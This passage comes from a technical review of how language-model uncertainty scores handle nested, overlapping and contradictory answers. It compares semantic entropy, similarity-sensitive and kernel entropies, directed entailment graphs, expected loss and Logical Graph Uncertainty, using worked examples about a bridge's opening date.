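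Hoche and colleagues treat 0.29 as an error by the NLI model, on the grounds that both answers in each pair state the same fact. Their own example casts doubt on this, because the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one adds that he published the book in 1859. The pair is nested, since only the long answer entails the other, and an NLI model is right to return "neutral" when tested on whether the short answer entails the long one.

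This test measures similarity by averaging the entailment probabilities in the two directions. A perfect model would give equivalent pairs a score of 1 and nested pairs about 0.5. Nesting alone can't explain an average as low as 0.29, so the NLI model must also have missed many real entailments. The low score for sentences paired with short reference answers also suggests this. Still, some of the gap between 0.29 and 1 reflects a real difference between the answers.

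### Training an operator on correct answers

As an alternative, Hoche and colleagues trained a sentence encoder for this task. They sampled ten answers from one language model for each of 3,160 questions, and a second model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one.

Each training example consists of two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question. If s is the similarity between two answers, the training minimises

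loss = max(0, s(right₁, wrong) − s(right₁, right₂) + 0.2)

The loss is zero when the similarity between the two right answers exceeds the similarity between a right answer and the wrong one by at least 0.2. All three answers address the same question, so the encoder cannot separate them by topic and has to rely on the words that give the answer.

The encoder is not trained on pairs of wrong answers that mean the same thing, but it seems to group them anyway. In one example, two ways of saying that Madrid is the capital of France had a similarity of 0.980. Grouping them matters because a model that repeats the same mistake should get a low uncertainty score.

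Hoche and colleagues put the new operator into seven existing scores and tested them on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of which involved questions about images. The operator improved performance in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The best modified score had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing score. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. Because the encoder processes each answer only once, comparing 20 answers took about 0.03 seconds instead of more than a second.

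These results are good evidence that the operator matters, but the size of the gain depends on how weak the baseline was. On one dataset, WebQuestions, semantic entropy scored 0.49, which is no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues had reported an average of 0.790 with older models, but their prompt asked for one brief sentence, and they used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length and used an NLI model, which together produce many pairs like the Darwin example. The gain could be much smaller for short answers.

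The count of 120 also makes the claim that operators matter more than aggregators look more certain than it is. Among the scores that relied on an NLI model, switching from one score to another raised the mean AUROC from 0.61 to 0.68, nearly as much as the new operator added to the better of the two.

### Two correct answers may differ in meaning

The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning. Nested answers break this assumption. If someone was born on 16 August 1958, both "1958" and "16 August 1958" are correct, but only the full date gives the day.

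The effect of such a pair on the encoder depends on the reference answer. If the reference is "1958", the judging model will probably accept both answers, and training pulls them together. But if the reference is the full date, the judging model may reject "1958" as incomplete, and training pushes the two answers apart.

A coarse reference can cause a worse error. When the reference is "1958", a judge that checks only the year will accept both "12 March 1958" and "16 August 1958". Training then treats the two dates as equivalent even though they contradict each other, which is the same problem as in set B.

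The published results don't show how often this happens. The trained encoder gave the pairs of short and long correct answers a mean similarity of 0.80, so it has learned to ignore at least some added detail. This helps when the question asks who wrote a book and the extra detail is its publication date, but it hurts when the question asks for a date and the extra detail is the day. Including the question in the encoder's input should help it distinguish these cases, but removing the question only lowered the mean AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742.

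Hoche and colleagues group two answers when their similarity is above 0.5. The pairs with a changed key fact had a mean similarity of 0.45 after training, so some contradictory answers are probably grouped together. Raising the threshold to 0.7 improved the mean AUROC of the count version from 0.724 to 0.751, and they tried no higher value. But the correct sentences and short reference answers had a mean similarity of only 0.57, so a threshold of 0.7 would separate many of them.

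No threshold makes the relation transitive. Two answers can each have a similarity of 0.6 to a third but as low as −0.28 to each other. If the third is "the 1920s" and the others are "1926" and "1929", the groups can again depend on which answer comes first.

### Choosing an operator

Four kinds of operator are practical for short factual answers, and they make different errors on nested pairs.

| Operator | Result for "1926" and "the 1920s" | Likely error |
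|---|---|---|
| NLI model | A label in each direction | Misses the entailment and returns "neutral" twice |
| Language model as judge | A label in each direction | Treats related answers as equivalent, or splits equivalent ones |
| Trained encoder | One similarity value | Loses the direction and may merge or split the pair |
| Date or place parser | An exact relation | Cannot read the answer, or picks out the wrong date |

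An NLI model needs little compute, runs locally and remains a common default. CVS Health's *Semantic Sets Confidence*, the documentation for a feature of an open-source library, describes grouping answers by mutual entailment with DeBERTa and counting the groups. That count is 2 for sets A, C and D. When an NLI model misses the entailment from "1926" to "the 1920s", the two answers look unrelated, and even the looser rule puts them in separate groups.

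A language model is the most flexible choice because it can follow instructions about the level of detail, such as "treat two dates as the same if they agree on the year". But McCabe and colleagues found that it was not clearly more accurate than an NLI model. They used 131 questions with several right answers each, such as "Identify a programming language designed by Microsoft." One person sorted 100 sampled answers to each question into groups. When the answers had more than one meaning, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the person on 84% of pairs and the NLI model on 85%. When all the answers meant the same thing, GPT-4o-mini agreed on 80% and the NLI model on 89%, so GPT-4o-mini wrongly split about a fifth of the pairs.

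The best of the general sentence encoders in the same test came close to the other two operators, but agreement on questions with several meanings ranged from 66% to 82% depending on the distance threshold. None of these checks measures how well an operator recognises nesting, because the human labels record only whether two answers belong together. An evaluator who expects nested answers should label a sample of pairs with the five relations (equivalent, nested, overlapping, unrelated and exclusive) and measure the operator's errors on each relation.

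For dates, a parser can avoid most of the judgement. It turns each answer into a range of days, so "1926" becomes 1 January to 31 December 1926. A range from a to b entails a range from c to d if c ≤ a and b ≤ d. The two exclude each other if b < c or d < a. They overlap if they share some days but neither contains the other. The parser can therefore distinguish overlapping ranges from unrelated answers, which two NLI labels cannot do.

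The errors come from parsing the text. "Around 1926" has no exact limits, "the twenties" doesn't specify a century, and "01/05/1926" is in January or May depending on the country. If a sentence says work began in 1923 and the bridge opened in 1926, the parser has to choose the right date. For places, the parser needs a database of which cities lie in which regions and countries, and shared names such as Georgia can lead it to the wrong entry.

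For questions about dates or places, the most reliable method is probably to use a parser for the answers it can read and a language model, checked against human labels, for the rest. The system should store the entailment label for each direction instead of reducing every pair to "same" or "different". Scores that use one-way entailment need those labels, and the system cannot recover the labels after merging the answers into groups.

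## Scores based on graded similarity and expected loss

Graded scores give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1 and compute the uncertainty from those values. This lets "1926" and "the 1920s" count as partly similar, whereas a rule that puts each answer in exactly one group has to treat them as either the same or different. Because graded scores don't use groups, the order of the samples doesn't affect them.

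### Similarity-sensitive entropy

The idea comes from ecology, where Shannon entropy is a common measure of biodiversity. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, object that the usual measures rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. They build on a formula from Ricotta and Szeidl (2006), in *Towards a unifying approach to diversity measures*, which applies to sampled answers as easily as to species:

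H = −(p₁ ln w₁ + p₂ ln w₂ + … + pₖ ln wₖ), where wᵢ = zᵢ₁p₁ + zᵢ₂p₂ + … + zᵢₖpₖ

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i and zᵢⱼ is the similarity between answers i and j. Every answer has similarity 1 to itself, so the weight wᵢ is the share of answer i plus the shares of the other answers, each multiplied by its similarity to answer i. If different answers all have similarity 0, the formula gives ordinary entropy. Cheng and Vlachos (2024) point out in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy* that it gives semantic entropy if similarities are 1 within groups of equivalent answers and 0 between groups.

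In set A (four "the 1920s", six "1926"), suppose the two answers have a similarity of 0.5. The weight of "1926" is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the weight of "the 1920s" is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.7) = 0.277, down from 0.673. In set D (five "1926", five "1931"), the two years exclude each other, so a similarity of 0 is appropriate and the entropy stays at 0.693. The entropies of the two sets now differ by about 0.42 instead of 0.020.

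Leinster and Cobbold prefer to report e raised to the power H, which they call an effective number. Set D has 2 effective answers and set A has 1.32, so A is only slightly more varied than a set with a single answer.

The similarity of 0.5 between a year and its decade is a choice that the formula does not determine, and the score depends heavily on it. Set A scores 0.578 with a similarity of 0.1 and 0.049 with a similarity of 0.9.

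With three or more answers and some choices of similarity, similarity-sensitive entropy can also rise on average when the model learns something relevant, which Shannon entropy never does. Gallego, Vani and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *GAIT* that two conditions on the similarities would prevent this. Miller found a counterexample, but also proved that the average never rises when similarity decays exponentially with distance along a line, as it could when the answers are years. The possible rise matters to anyone who uses the fall in the score to measure how much a retrieved document helped the model.

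### When similar wording hides a contradiction

"The bridge opened in 1926" and "The bridge opened in 1931" differ in only two digits. A general-purpose sentence encoder may well give them a similarity of about 0.9, as happened when Hoche and colleagues tested answers with a key fact changed. Each answer in set D then has a weight of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the entropy is −ln 0.95 = 0.051. The contradictory set D now has lower entropy than A, so it looks safer.

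Errors of this kind can lower the score but not raise it. Miller notes that raising any similarity lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged, so the result never exceeds ordinary entropy. Graded similarity can correct a score that overstates uncertainty, but it can also hide real uncertainty.

Cheng and Vlachos sampled 128 translations of each sentence and found that the encoder's similarity between random samples could consistently exceed 0.8. They therefore raised every similarity to a power, which they tuned on separate data. For English to German, tuning raised the rank correlation between the score and estimated translation quality from 0.304 to 0.487, compared with 0.371 for ordinary entropy. The chosen power was about 400, which turns a similarity of 0.99 into 0.017 and 0.9 into almost zero, so only near-perfect matches still count.

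A nearest-neighbour score does something similar. Classical nearest-neighbour estimates of entropy measure how far each data point lies from the closest other point. The version for N sampled answers replaces the single closest point with a sum dominated by the closest answers:

U = −(1/N) × the sum over i of ln(exp(sᵢ₁/τ) + exp(sᵢ₂/τ) + … + exp(sᵢₙ/τ))

Here n = N, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between answers i and j, and a smaller τ gives close matches more influence. Adding the constant ln N + 1/τ makes the score 0 when all the answers are identical and doesn't affect any ranking. The resulting score equals similarity-sensitive entropy with each similarity s replaced by exp(−(1 − s)/τ). With τ = 1 and the original similarities of 0.5 and 0, set A scores 0.210 and set D scores 0.380. With τ = 0.1, A scores 0.666, so the nested pair gets almost no partial credit.

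No such rescaling can correct the encoder's mistake on set D. If the contradictory pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the nested pair 0.5, any rescaling that preserves their order still gives the contradictory pair a similarity at least as high as the nested pair's. At best, D scores 0.020 higher than A, the same gap as under ordinary entropy.

A similarity designed for the task works better. Cheng and Vlachos also tried to predict how many of the names in a reference translation the model would reproduce. For Estonian to English, ordinary entropy had a rank correlation of 0.006 with the result, the tuned encoder similarity reached 0.239, and a similarity that compared only the names reached 0.500. For dates, the equivalent would be to compare only the dates.

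The right similarity measure can be hard to guess in advance. In *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024) used the same formula to predict how long people spend reading each word. Similarity of meaning significantly improved the predictions on two of four datasets, but similarity of spelling or part of speech did not significantly improve them on any.

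### Kernel language entropy

Kernel language entropy compares answers through a network of links. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Link every pair of answers. An NLI model labels the pair in both directions, with 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the two values are added. Equivalent answers get a link of strength 2, nested answers 1.5, unrelated answers 1 and exclusive answers 0.
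2. Imagine placing heat on one answer and letting it spread along the links for a time t. The amount that reaches each other answer measures how closely the two are connected, directly or through intermediates. In matrix form this "heat kernel" is K = exp(−tL), where L has each answer's total link strength on the diagonal and minus the individual link strengths elsewhere.
3. Rescale K so that each diagonal entry is 1/N, find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, and compute −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ). This quantity, the von Neumann entropy, comes from quantum physics.

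The eigenvalues replace the group shares in the entropy formula. If heat spreads evenly over all ten answers, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is 0. If no heat moves, all ten eigenvalues are 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping of the answers, some matrix of this kind gives exactly the semantic entropy.

The table below gives the scores for the bridge sets, assuming a perfect NLI model and the default time of 0.3. The similarity-sensitive column uses a similarity of 0.5 for nested pairs and 0 for exclusive ones.

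| Set | Ordinary entropy | Similarity-sensitive entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.673 | 0.277 | 0.303 |
| B | 1.089 | 0.559 | 0.864 |
| C | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.211 |
| D | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.373 |

Both graded scores rank set D first and set B second, and neither depends on the order of the samples. The two scores have different scales. Ten identical answers have a kernel language entropy of 0.153 rather than zero because diffusion in the heat kernel is incomplete. Set C still has the lowest score in every column, despite its weak support for "1926".

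Nikitin and colleagues tested the method on 12 models and five datasets, with ten sampled answers per question. The heat-kernel version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 model-dataset combinations. With Llama 2 70B Chat, it scored 0.84 against 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.87 against 0.74 on biomedical questions. The advantage was clear for models trained to follow instructions but marginal for the others. Asking Llama 2 70B Chat whether its own answer was true scored 0.86 on the biomedical questions, but this approach did worse than the heat kernel in 83% of all the combinations.

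One example from Nikitin and colleagues suggests that nesting explains part of the improvement. A model answered correctly that James Hutton introduced the geological principle of uniformitarianism. Some answers gave only his name, and others added that he was Scottish, or that he introduced it in 1785 or in the eighteenth century. The grouping step matched only two answers as equivalent, so the uncertainty score was high, whereas kernel language entropy took the one-way entailments into account. They found this example by searching for questions on which the two scores differed most, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

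### Tolerance of noisy comparisons

Graded scores are also less sensitive to mistaken comparisons. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing, but the comparison operator wrongly gives one pair a similarity of 0. The similarity-sensitive entropy rises from 0 to 0.021. A program that groups answers by comparing each one with the first member of each group still gives an entropy of 0 unless the pair includes the first answer. In that case, the other answer in the pair starts its own group and the entropy rises to 0.325. Nine of the 45 pairs include the first answer, so the error averaged over all pairs is 0.065, about three times that of the graded score.

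Kernel language entropy can also score set D above set A after a worse mistake by the NLI model. If the model labels every pair of "1926" and "1931" neutral instead of contradictory, D's score drops from 1.373 to 0.612, still about twice A's. The two-way grouping rule handles this mistake better. It puts the two answers in separate groups under either label, so D's score doesn't change.

The defence works best when errors are scattered. An encoder that gives one pair of "1926" and "1931" a similarity of 0.9 will do the same for all 25 such pairs in set D, so averaging over them does not remove the error.

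### Uncertainty as expected loss

All these scores leave open what the similarity should represent. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, propose that it should be a utility: how useful one answer would be if another were correct. They then treat the sampled answers as the model's beliefs about the correct one. The best answer has the highest average utility over the samples, and the uncertainty is the loss that remains even with that answer. If the highest possible utility is 1, this is

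uncertainty = 1 − the highest expected utility of any available answer

In set A, with half credit for nested answers, the expected utilities equal the weights from similarity-sensitive entropy, which are 0.8 for "1926" and 0.7 for "the 1920s". The best answer is therefore "1926", and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Gallego and colleagues describe such a weight as how satisfied we would be with one item as a summary of the whole set, which is close to a utility.

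Changing the utility changes which disagreements count:

| Utility | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for the same answer only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Half credit for a nested answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Full credit for the same decade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Set B is the most uncertain in the first row and perfectly certain in the last.

The loss also depends on which answers are allowed. In the second row, the best answer for B is "the 1920s". If a form accepts only years, the best answer is "1926" or "1929", and the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If the system shows a random sample instead of the best answer, the relevant loss is the average over samples, which is 0.24 for set A with half credit. With a symmetric utility, this average is Rao's quadratic entropy, an older ecological measure of the expected difference between two random individuals. Wang and Holmes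 conclude that the uncertainty measure should match the way the system chooses its answer.

They also describe a model that is certain of an answer but varies the supporting facts it gives. Few of its responses entail one another, so semantic entropy is high. The measured uncertainty is zero if the utility ignores which supporting facts the model gives. In their translation experiments, the utility was chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters, so differences in wording affected the measured uncertainty.

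Another advantage of expected loss is that its calibration can be checked. If a set of answers has an average expected utility of 0.8, their average utility against the reference answers should also be about 0.8. Wang and Holmes checked this on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, using models from 2024 and ten samples per question. GPT-4o mini rated how consistent the answers were. Expected loss was generally better calibrated than two methods that prompt the model for its confidence. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit misconceptions that the model repeats across samples, and no score based on disagreement can detect these.

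The method treats the samples as the model's beliefs, so a badly calibrated model will produce badly calibrated losses. Wang and Holmes acknowledge that less principled scores may work better in that case. Coarse answers add another difficulty, because a sample of "the 1920s" doesn't identify which year would earn full credit.

### Partial agreement, mild conflict and direction

Suppose an evaluator gives "1926" and "1927" a similarity of 0.5 because they are only a year apart. Four answers of "1927" and six of "1926" then have a similarity-sensitive entropy of 0.277, the same as set A. But the answers in A can all be true, while at least four in the new set are false. No formula that uses only the similarities can distinguish partial agreement from a small conflict.

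A symmetric similarity also doesn't record which answer is coarser. If the shares in set A were reversed, so that six answers were "the 1920s" and four were "1926", support for 1926 would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, but similarity-sensitive entropy and kernel language entropy would stay the same.

As Leinster and Cobbold make clear, the formula doesn't require similarity to be symmetric. Discord, the measure of conflict that Klir and Parviz criticised, is similarity-sensitive entropy in bits with a directional similarity, where zᵢⱼ is the fraction of the years in answer j that also lie in answer i. Strife, their replacement, uses the fraction of the years in answer i that also lie in answer j. Reversing the shares in set A raises discord from 0.39 to 0.45 bits. Kernel language entropy can't use a directional similarity, because von Neumann entropy requires a symmetric matrix. A utility can be directional,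 since it compares a response with a possible correct answer. If the bridge opened in 1926, the response "the 1920s" is true but vague, but if we know only that it opened in the 1920s, the response "1926" may be false.

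## Scores based on one-way entailment and contradiction

Semantic entropy and kernel language entropy combine the NLI labels for the two directions into one symmetric value. Several newer scores keep the directions separate.

These scores use graphs instead of groups. Grouping needs a comparison that is symmetric and transitive, as Liang and colleagues point out in their survey, while a graph needs neither property. Set B (four "the 1920s", three "1926", three "1929") was hard to group because the decade is compatible with both years, but a graph can link "the 1920s" to each.

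### A random walk over the answers

*LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents each sampled answer as a node in a directed graph. The weight of the arrow from one answer to another is the NLI model's probability that the first entails the second. With a perfect NLI model, the arrow from "1926" to "the 1920s" has weight 1 and the arrow back has weight 0. Each answer also has an arrow to itself, because every answer entails itself.

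Imagine a walker who moves from answer to answer, choosing each arrow with a probability proportional to its weight. In set A (four "the 1920s", six "1926"), a walker at "1926" is equally likely to step to any of the ten answers. A walker at "the 1920s" can reach only the four decade answers and never gets back to a year. Da and colleagues put these step probabilities in a matrix P, form the "random-walk Laplacian" L = I − P (I is the identity matrix), find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, and compute

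U = max(0, 1 − λ₁) + max(0, 1 − λ₂) + … + max(0, 1 − λₙ)

The score is 1 when all n answers entail one another and n when no answer entails any other. For the bridge sets, it equals the sum of the probabilities, one for each distinct answer, that a walker at that answer lands on it again at the next step. In set A that probability is 0.6 for "1926" and 1 for "the 1920s", so U = 1.6.

An earlier score applies the same formula to the average of the two entailment probabilities, which gives a nested pair a weight of 0.5 in both directions. The table compares the two versions, again assuming a perfect NLI model.

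| Set | Directions averaged | Directions kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| B | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| C | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| D | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Keeping the entailment directions separate doesn't change the ranking, and it makes set A look more uncertain. The benefit is that the score depends on which answer is coarser. If six answers in set A were "the 1920s" and four were "1926", the directed score would fall from 1.60 to 1.40, while the averaged score would stay at 1.32. Someone who needs the year might object to that fall, because fewer samples would name it.

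Neither version uses contradictions, so five answers of "1926" and five of "on a Sunday" would score 2.00, the same as the five "1926" and five "1931" in set D.

Da and colleagues also add a measure of shared words to each weight, which brings back a problem with similar wording. "The bridge opened in 1926" and "The bridge opened in 1931" share four of their six distinct words, which adds 0.67 to the weights in both directions. If all the answers are full sentences like these, D scores 1.50 and A scores 1.31, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.19.

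### Completing vague answers

Short fragments are hard for an NLI model to compare, so Da and colleagues rewrite the answers first. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, splits each answer into claims, extends each claim using the question, and joins the results. In their example, the question is how many students became heroes. "These three" becomes "Three students became heroes", and a list of three names becomes a sentence saying that those students became heroes. The rewritten list entails the rewritten count, a nested relation that was not apparent in the original fragments.

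This step can fill in missing words, such as by turning "the 1920s" into "The bridge opened in the 1920s", but it has no basis for adding missing facts, such as the exact year. It can also make answers agree when the originals did not. One original answer said only that Andrew and his two friends went to help someone, and the rewritten version adds that they became heroes.

Most of the reported results are for the directed score combined with an existing score. Da and colleagues standardise the two scores across all the questions in a test and average them. On questions about a passage of text, with answers from GPT-3.5, this raised the AUROC of all 11 existing scores. The AUROC for counting groups rose from 0.510 to 0.666, but the AUROC for the eigenvalue score with averaged directions rose only from 0.677 to 0.681. This second comparison is the closest the results come to testing the effect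 of direction itself, and even its small gain could come partly from the rewriting or the shared-word measure.

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a directed graph, but weights each arrow by the probability of entailment plus half the probability of neutral. Unrelated answers then have a weight of 0.5 in both directions and mutually exclusive answers a weight of 0, so contradictions do affect the score. A search arranges the answers into nested groups to minimize the entropy of a random walk over the graph, and the resulting entropy is the score. In tests on newer models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3), the average AUROC for each model was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than for kernel language entropy. The paper is inconsistent about whether DeBERTa or GPT-5-mini judged entailment for the new score. If it was GPT-5-mini, part of the advantage may come from better entailment judgments, since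 kernel language entropy used DeBERTa.

### How Logical Graph Uncertainty works

Logical Graph Uncertainty, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, uses both one-way entailment and contradiction. It has seven steps:

1. Group equivalent answers with the two-way entailment test, and find each group's share of the samples.
2. Draw an arrow from one group to another whenever the first entails the second. Arrows therefore run from specific to general, as from "1926" to "the 1920s".
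3. Find the "roots", which are the groups that no arrow leads to. No other sampled answer entails a root, so the roots are the most specific answers in the sample.
4. Give each root a total, made up of its own share and the shares of all the groups it entails, directly or through a chain of arrows. A general answer counts in full towards every root that entails it.
5. Divide the totals by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the result.
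6. Find the density of contradictions, d, which is the fraction of pairs of roots that contradict each other. If there is only one root, d is 0.
7. Multiply the entropy by 1 + d.

If q₁ to qₖ are the rescaled totals of the k roots, the score is

U = −(1 + d)(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₖ ln qₖ)

In set B, "1926" and "1929" are both roots, and each entails "the 1920s". Each has a total of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling. The entropy is 0.693, the two years contradict each other, and the score is 2 × 0.693 = 1.386.

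| Set | Roots and totals | Entropy | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "1926": 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | "1926": 0.7, "1929": 0.7 | 0.693 | 1 | 1.386 |
| C | "1926": 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | "1926": 0.5, "1931": 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | 1.386 |

Set A scores 0, which is correct if nested answers don't count as disagreement. Set B's score doesn't depend on the order of the answers, because the program counts the decade answers towards both years and never has to assign them to just one.

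Checking only the roots for contradictions loses nothing when the labels are correct. If "the 1920s" contradicts "the 1930s", then any year that entails the first also contradicts any year that entails the second.

Dong and colleagues multiply the entropy by 1 + d instead of adding d to it. They argue that adding d would give a nonzero uncertainty score even for a model that has settled on one answer. But under their definition, d is 0 when there is a single root, so adding it would not change the score. The argument does hold when the samples nearly agree. For nine answers of "1926" and one of "1931", multiplying gives 0.650 and adding gives 1.325.

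### A single specific answer can decide the score

Set C (nine "the 1920s", one "1926") also scores 0, although only one answer in ten gives the year. Dong and colleagues describe a root's total as the sample's evidential support for it. In set C, nine-tenths of the total for "1926" comes from answers of "the 1920s", which "1926" entails but which give no reason to prefer 1926 to 1923. Under the earlier definition, the support for "1926" is only 0.1.

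The score stays at 0 however much more detailed one answer is than another. For example, nine answers of "the twentieth century" and one of "1 May 1926" score 0. If the system shows the user the exact date, the score suggests complete confidence in a day that the model produced only once.

The score for such a model is also unstable. Replacing one of the decade answers in set C with "1929" creates two contradictory roots with totals of 0.9 each. The score jumps from 0 to 1.386, while ordinary entropy rises only from 0.325 to 0.639. Suppose a model writes "the 1920s" 80% of the time, "1926" 10% of the time and "1929" 10% of the time. Ten samples have a 41% chance of including both years, which gives a score close to 1.386. Otherwise the score is exactly 0, and this difference is due entirely to sampling.

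The tie between B and D has a different cause. All ten answers in B support the 1920s, whereas the answers in D disagree even about the decade. The decade answers in B add the same amount to both years' totals, and after the rescaling in step 5, the score no longer reflects that the two years share a decade. Someone who needs only the decade can convert every answer to its decade before computing the score, which gives 0 for B and 1.386 for D.

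Vague answers can even raise the score. Six answers of "1926" and one of "1929" give a score of 0.820. Adding three answers of "the 1920s", which contradict neither year, changes the totals to 0.9 and 0.4, a more even split than six to one, and the score rises to 1.234.

When every answer names a year, all the roots contradict each other and the score is exactly twice the ordinary entropy. This doubling preserves the ranking among such questions and can only change how they rank against questions whose answers are nested or compatible.

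A practical remedy for set C is to report the support for the displayed answer next to the score. This distinguishes C from A, where the support for "1926" is 0.6. Non-specificity would also distinguish them.

### Where the description and the definitions disagree

Dong and colleagues define arrows as running from specific answers to general ones, so no arrow leads to "1926" or "1929", and each is its own root. A general answer merges into the specific answers that entail it, but two different specific answers never merge with each other. Set B therefore has an entropy of 0.693 even before the contradiction factor. This conflicts with the paper's claim that specific years which all imply "the 1920s" collapse onto a single root and keep the entropy low.

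The same applies to answers that are compatible without being nested. "Between 1924 and 1927" and "between 1926 and 1929" are separate roots that don't contradict each other, so an even split between them scores 0.693. This is half the score of an even split between two exclusive years, which improves on semantic entropy but is still far from 0. An even split between "1926" and "on a Sunday" also scores 0.693, although both answers can be complete and correct.

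When no answer entails another, the score equals semantic entropy only if no answers contradict each other either. The paper leaves out this second condition. Set D has no arrows, but its score is 1.386 and its semantic entropy is 0.693. The score is also about double in one of the paper's examples. Asked which actor plays Ducky on the television series *NCIS*, a model named five different people, all of them wrong. Semantic entropy was 0.61 and Logical Graph Uncertainty was 1.23.

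### How well it detects wrong answers

Dong and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SQuAD, the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. In the main tests, they weighted groups by token probabilities. Besides AUROC, they measured average accuracy as a system declines more and more questions, and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

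Logical Graph Uncertainty had the best value in roughly half of the 96 combinations of model, dataset and measure. Its AUROC was higher than that of semantic entropy in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was 7.1 percentage points, from 0.681 to 0.752, for Falcon-7b-instruct on Natural Questions. Even there, the 95% intervals overlap, since they extend about 0.05 on each side, so the consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gap.

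In the other four it was lower, by at most 0.004. This contradicts the paper's statement that the method never does worse than semantic entropy, although the differences are too small to matter.

Logical Graph Uncertainty ranked only slightly ahead of kernel language entropy. Among six methods, their average AUROC ranks were 1.54 and 1.63, compared with 3.08 for semantic entropy. When Dong and colleagues estimated the group shares by counting, as in the bridge examples, kernel language entropy had the higher AUROC in 29 of the 32 combinations. Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, and for those models the evidence favours kernel language entropy for ranking answers.

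Logical Graph Uncertainty had a clearer lead in calibration. On SQuAD with the model Falcon-7b, its calibration error was 0.071, compared with 0.206 for semantic entropy and 0.270 for kernel language entropy. But Dong and colleagues converted the scores to confidences by assigning 1 to the lowest score in each test and 0 to the highest, so the confidence in one answer depends on the other questions in the test, and one extreme score can shift all the other confidences. A system that needs probabilities would have to fit a conversion on separate data, which might change the ranking of the methods.

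### Does the gain come from entailment?

The gain over semantic entropy was larger where one-way entailment between sampled answers was more common. The correlation was 0.572, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Dong and colleagues think this confirms that the method benefits from structure that semantic entropy discards.

Their own tests of the separate components complicate that reading. For Falcon-7b-instruct on Natural Questions, the AUROC rose at each stage:

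| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.681 |
| Entropy over the roots only | 0.721 |
| With the shares of general answers added to the roots | 0.735 |
| With the contradiction factor | 0.752 |

More than half of the gain came from dropping the general answers, and some of the rest came from adding their shares to the roots. Both steps depend on one-way entailment, so this case supports the explanation.

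SQuAD had the highest rate of one-way entailment of the four datasets, so nesting seemed most common there. But with Llama 3 8B, using entailment alone raised the AUROC only from 0.655 to 0.658, and adding the contradiction factor raised it to 0.714. Since nearly all the gain came from contradictions, the correlation may reflect some other feature of these questions, such as longer or more varied answers, that produces both more entailment labels and more contradictions.

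For nested answers, the argument for the method depends more on how it is defined than on its test results. Set A scores 0, but it is still unclear how often this prevents a false alarm on real questions.

The way the tests graded answers adds to the doubt. GPT-3.5 was prompted to judge whether the model's answer expressed the same meaning as a reference answer. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model answers "1998", a grader following this prompt should mark the answer wrong. A score that treats these nested answers as agreeing then looks worse for doing so.

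The grader and most of the models are also old. Five of the eight models are from the Llama 2, Falcon and first Mistral families of 2023, and the most recent, Qwen3-32B, is from 2025. AUROC also improved for Qwen3-32B, rising by between 4 and 6 points on three datasets, but fell by 0.4 points on TriviaQA.

### Errors in the labels

The method relies on DeBERTa to identify every entailment and contradiction. Dong and colleagues checked whether its labels are consistent. They took 4,863 cases in which one answer entailed a second and the second entailed a third. In 97.0% of them, DeBERTa also labelled the first as entailing the third. Of 5,339 pairs that DeBERTa labelled as contradictions in one direction, 92.8% had the same label in the other.

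These figures show that the labels are mostly consistent with one another, but not that they are correct. A model that missed half of all entailments could still label the ones it detected consistently. The 97.0% figure also matters less than it seems, because step 4 follows chains of arrows and so restores a missing link between the first answer and the third.

Errors on direct links are more serious. If the NLI model misses the entailment from "1926" to "the 1920s" and returns neutral, set A has two roots and scores 0.673. If it returns contradiction, the score is 1.346, almost as high as for D. Identical answers belong to one group, so one wrong label can change the score of the whole set. Wrong labels can also form a loop, in which each of three answers entails the next and the last entails the first. Then no group is a root and the score is undefined, so a program needs a rule for breaking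 loops.

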